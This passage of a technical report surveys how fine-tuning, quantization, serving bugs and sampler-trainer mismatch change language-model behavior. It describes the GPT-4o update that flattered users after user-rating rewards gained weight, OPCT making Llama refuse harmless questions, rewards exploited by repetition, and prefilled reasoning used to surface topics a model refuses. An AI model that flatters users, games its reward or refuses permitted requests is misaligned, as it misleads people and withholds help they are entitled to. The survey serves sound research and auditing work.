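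OPCT also preserved general abilities better. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks reduced its accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while OPCT preserved much more of it. However, the fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high and nine passes through the data instead of five, so the collapse may be weak evidence about the effects of training on fixed answers. In a third experiment, which taught models to mention relevant safety facts, OPCT made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to refuse harmless questions.

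### Copying the structure of a teacher's activations

OPSA and OPCT need a teacher that can evaluate the student's answers. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) study a teacher and student that perform different tasks, so they have no shared outputs to match. They trained teachers to classify distorted images into ten categories, then tried to pass this robustness on to students that classify images into 100 other categories and train only on clean images.

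BIRD adds a term to the student's ordinary loss that compares the student's activations with the teacher's on each batch of images. The term uses centered kernel alignment, which compares only the geometry of the activations, so the activations themselves can differ. A competing method, Hints, uses a linear map to predict the teacher's activations from the student's.

For the small network MobileNetV2, accuracy on a mix of clean and distorted images was 51.3% before the transfer, 51.5% with Hints and 54.8% with BIRD. Across three kinds of network, BIRD closed 33% of the gap to students trained on distorted images, compared with 16% for the next best method. BIRD sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, and it requires someone to choose which layers to compare.

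A measure nearer the output is not always better, since BIRD and Hints both compare activations and only BIRD worked well. BIRD's success is surprising because the same similarity measure stayed above 0.9 in a quantized language model that could barely predict text. In BIRD, though, the ordinary training loss keeps the student able to do its task, and the similarity term only has to influence how it does so.

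Pogoncheff and Beyeler also report that BIRD improved safety alignment in language models when they combined it with direct preference optimization. But their detailed results are for image tasks, such as recognizing a blurred truck, which are very different from refusing a disguised request.

### Cost, noise and gaming

A measure closer to the outcome usually takes longer to compute, but how much longer varies greatly. The figures below come from Deshpande, Zhao and colleagues, Wee and colleagues, and Han and colleagues.

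| Change | Additional training cost |
|---|---|
| Probe term in an SAE for GPT-2 small | 21% longer per optimization step |
| DRQ on Llama 3.1 8B at 3 bits | About 6 minutes |
| Alignment-aware quantization of Llama 2 7B | 26 minutes instead of 22 |
| OPCT against agreeing with users | About 16 hours per run instead of 0.4 |

OPCT is slow because the model has to write new answers throughout training, and each run cost roughly $17 instead of $1.50. For quantization, even an output-based loss added only a few minutes, so saving time is a weak reason for a developer to use squared error alone.

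Noise would be a larger problem if OPSA and OPCT trained on outcomes directly. Checking for refusal gives one yes-or-no result per answer, and a refusal rate of 95% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Both methods instead minimize an output error, which provides a signal at every token. They bring this error closer to the outcome by changing the texts they measure it on and the instructions the teacher receives.

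The researchers in these experiments used outcomes mainly to choose settings, and noise matters for that choice. As Wee and colleagues raised the number of tokens in the second term of their loss from 5 to 1,000, SafetyBench scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 57.0, 58.4, 57.4, 59.1, 60.1 and 59.7. Swings of about a point between neighboring settings suggest that chance plays a part. The researchers adopted the setting that scored 60.1 and reported that score as the model's main result, so it is probably somewhat too high. The gains of less than a point on the other two models better indicate what to expect.

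Fu and colleagues chose OPSA's instruction in a similar way, by measuring how often each candidate turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. In three models, instructions with a higher rate led to less harmful students. The rate is useful for selecting an instruction before training, but it is measured only on harmful requests, so an instruction to refuse everything would get the highest possible score.

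## Reports from deployed systems

Companies sometimes publish accounts of failures in systems that people were already using. Such an account shows that a failure happens in practice, but it can't show how often, because companies mostly write about failures that users noticed, and nobody counts the releases that went well.

### A GPT-4o update that did well in tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

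OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests run before the release. Evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

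Over the weekend after the release, early usage and feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured the wrong outcome, since people can like an answer that is bad for them. It also wasn't independent of training, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a reward signal.

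OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In a hypothetical case, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. The flattering answer gets the higher total once user ratings make up more than 25% of the reward. If their weight starts at 16%, a change that adds 5 percentage points leaves the honest answer ahead, but two such changes raise the weight to 26% and put the flattering answer ahead.

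OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy for the individual changes, so outsiders can't tell which one mattered most. They also can't tell whether the update was a case of reward overoptimization, in which further training against the same reward makes the answers worse.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that ran the models. *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, an article by The Decoder, reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality continuations too often. According to a summary by the software company Rootly, the last fault came from a compiler optimization that sometimes dropped the most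 probable token.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's account, reports that the routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, on August 5. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

At first the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the faults. An average score would hardly have revealed them in the early stage. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the success rate would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the 1.3-point standard error of a 1,000-question test with an 80% success rate. The faults also overlapped, and their symptoms differed between models and between the three kinds of hardware Anthropic used, which made it hard to identify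 one cause from the reports.

A fault that drops the most probable token can be serious and still produce a small average output error. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 90% and the software removes it. The software must then choose among the tokens that shared the other 10%. The KL divergence of the faulty distribution from the original is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. If this happened at one token in 10,000, the average would be 0.00023 nats per token, but about 5% of 500-token answers would contain such an error. The KL divergence of the original distribution from the faulty one would be infinite, because the faulty distribution gives the removed token zero probability.

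Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by September 12. It closed the incident on September 17.

### A model that censored again after quantization

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, refuses to discuss many subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about these subjects and released the result as R1-1776. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them. Its tests found no remaining political censorship.

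In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics a model refuses, rather than using a fixed list of questions. They wrote the start of the model's reasoning, for example an opening in which it begins to recall a list of forbidden topics, and let the model continue. They then generated six requests about each new topic and counted the topic as refused if the model refused at least three. Refused topics became starting points for the next round.

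In a test of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, the 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit original refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the original described the protests, but the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and refused.

Perplexity's public service behaved like the 8-bit copy. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model during development but was running the quantized one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

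Nobody has established the cause. A short online post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, conjectures that retraining may have changed the weights by less than the quantization step, so rounding undid the changes. With a step of 0.1, for example, an original weight of 0.52 and a retrained weight of 0.54 both round to 0.5.

That can't be the whole explanation if the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points. Raising all of them by 0.02 would then push a fifth of them over a threshold, and those would rise by 0.1. The average change would still be 0.02, with added noise. Rounding would erase the retraining completely only if the original weights were already close to the rounding points. The post suggests that this could be partly true because DeepSeek trained R1 in 8-bit precision, but the version that Rager and colleagues tested was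 based on Llama 3.3 70B. The post also suggests that retraining may have suppressed the refusals so narrowly that ordinary rounding noise brought them back. It proposes measuring how much each weight changed to help decide between these explanations.

The result is unusual, since controlled quantization studies rarely found large changes in average behavior with 8-bit weights.

### One set of weights and two sets of probabilities

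Reinforcement learning usually uses two programs that load the same model. A sampler, built for speed, generates the answers. A trainer then recomputes the probability of every token in them and adjusts the weights. The two programs add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of the widely used sampler vLLM, gives this as the reason exact agreement is difficult.

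Let μ be the sampler's probabilities and π the trainer's. The training formula averages over answers from π, but the answers come from μ. As Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, explain, the trainer can correct for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by the importance ratio

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) = Π_t π(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t)

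where Π_t means the product over all tokens t. Suppose the two programs differ by 0.1% at each of 2,000 tokens. If the trainer's probability is always the higher one, the ratio is 1.001^2000, or about 7.4. If the signs are random and independent, the errors mostly cancel. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √2000 = 0.045, so a typical ratio is about 1.05 or its inverse. For 20,000 tokens, the same calculations give about 480 million and 1.15.

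The larger figures can apply only to rare answers. Each program's probabilities add up to 1, so the average ratio over the sampler's own answers is 1. At most one answer in 7.4 can therefore have a ratio of 7.4 or more.

Real errors also vary greatly in size. The appendix of *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report by a model's developers, notes that one or a few tokens often trigger a collapse in training. Such a token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but 0.01 in the trainer, while the typical gap was about 0.001. That token alone changes the ratio by a factor of 40, as much as about 3,700 tokens that are each off by 0.1% in the same direction.

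Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how a token's ratio depends on the model's confidence. If p is the trainer's probability and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the ratio is

p + (1 − p)e^ε

For ε = 1, this is 1.02 when p is 99% and 2.5 when p is 10%. Large values of ε are more common in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. In one such model, e^ε averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. A few tokens can therefore dominate a correction that uses the exact ratio. Many developers cap the ratio, which limits the noise but leaves part of the bias.

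### Training runs that collapsed

Developers ran into this problem before they had a standard explanation for it. According to the report on *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the gap between the two programs stopped the reward from rising. The developers compared the layers, traced the problem to the one that produces the logits, and fixed it by running that layer in 32 bits. In August, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported tokens that had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. The next month, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), working at ByteDance, described four runs with Qwen3 14B that learned steadily for a while and then collapsed despite the usual remedies.

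Benchmark scores did not reveal the mismatch. Qi and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. BF16, the usual choice, has values 0.8% apart just above 1, while FP16 has values 0.1% apart. The model scored 62.4% in BF16 and 63.1% in FP16 on one mathematics test, and 29.9% and 30.9% on another, but the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

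They then trained the model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. With a standard algorithm in BF16, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, and then fell. With FP16, accuracy reached about 99%.

These comparisons change the precision of the whole computation, which could have other effects. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by changing only the sampler, so that its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With an ordinary sampler, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With the matching sampler, the reward reached 0.75 and the score reached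 0.53.

The usual KL estimates didn't show the start of a collapse in a smaller model. The model's reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimates stayed close to those of the healthy run. In this setup, the trainer computed both the old and new probabilities, so the estimates didn't include the sampler.

A small mismatch can cause this much damage because its effect is systematic. When the answers come from the trainer's own distribution, the updates for better and worse tokens balance, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average. When they come from a different sampler, an extra term remains in the average update. Following earlier work, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes this term as pulling the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's at points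 in an answer where the expected result is good, and pushing them away where it is bad.

### Disagreement about the cause

Qi and colleagues call BF16 the root cause of the mismatch. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes trying FP16 but keeping BF16, because computing a few operations in 32 bits in both programs made them agree closely enough for stable training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is fixed rounding noise, because in its experiments the mismatch grew during training and repeatedly halving the learning rate kept it under control.

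Li, Zhou and Lan separate two sources of mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. One is numerical and stayed roughly constant in their runs. The other arises when the sampler keeps using old weights while the trainer updates its own, and it grows because each biased update increases the mismatch for the next. A correction called score centering, which subtracts the average update expected under the sampler, worked well for the first source but not the second. With a quantized sampler, a small model trained with score centering solved 46.5% of arithmetic puzzles, the same as without any mismatch. With an outdated sampler, it solved 12.2%, compared with 32.0% when the researchers also weighted tokens by their importance ratio. But their runs lasted only 40 steps, while some of the reported collapses took hundreds, so the numerical mismatch might still grow later.

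A collapsed run doesn't by itself show that a mismatch caused the collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalog of failures in reinforcement learning, lists other possible causes, such as rewards that a model can exploit by repeating itself, tasks that are all too easy or too hard, and formulas that favor long answers. The ByteDance team later revised its report to limit its claims to the runs that supported them.

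### Checks that developers now use

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let some users try new versions before release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

Developers can monitor the gap between sampler and trainer during training. LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025) describes software that computes the absolute difference in log-probability between the two. Qi and colleagues found that this kind of gap grew before their runs collapsed, so it may give early warning. But an average can hide a large difference on a single token. If 99 of 100 tokens match exactly and the probability of the other differs by a factor of 40, the average difference in log-probability is only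 0.037.

Li, Zhou and Lan monitor the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the importance ratios w are spread:

(Σw)² / (n Σw²)

where n is the number of tokens. It is 1 if all ratios are equal. With 99 ratios of 1 and one of 40 it is 0.11, and the researchers copy the current weights to the sampler whenever it falls below 0.5. But if the odd ratio is 1/40, as for the token in the LongCat-Next report, the effective sample size is still 0.99. Developers who use this measure therefore also need to look at the largest gaps in both directions.

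Removing the numerical mismatch makes it unnecessary to interpret such measures. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* shows a run on Qwen3 1.7B in which the sampler and trainer produce bitwise identical results.

People who use an open model through a hosting company can't inspect the host's software, but they can compare its answers with those of other hosts. Moonshot AI, which develops the open model Kimi K2, publishes a test based on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run a search or a program. The test sends the same requests to several hosts and checks whether the model calls a tool when it does on Moonshot's own service, and whether the call has the required format.

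Tool calls are useful for comparing hosts because software can check their format without a judge, and because small differences in validity compound over a long task. If 99.9% of calls are valid on one host and 97% on another (hypothetical rates), a task that needs 50 valid calls in a row succeeds 95% of the time on the first host and 22% on the second. Running the test twice on the reference service shows how much results vary by chance. A host that passes could still be serving a model with altered refusals, like the quantized R1-1776, so Rager and colleagues recommend auditing the exact version that users receive.
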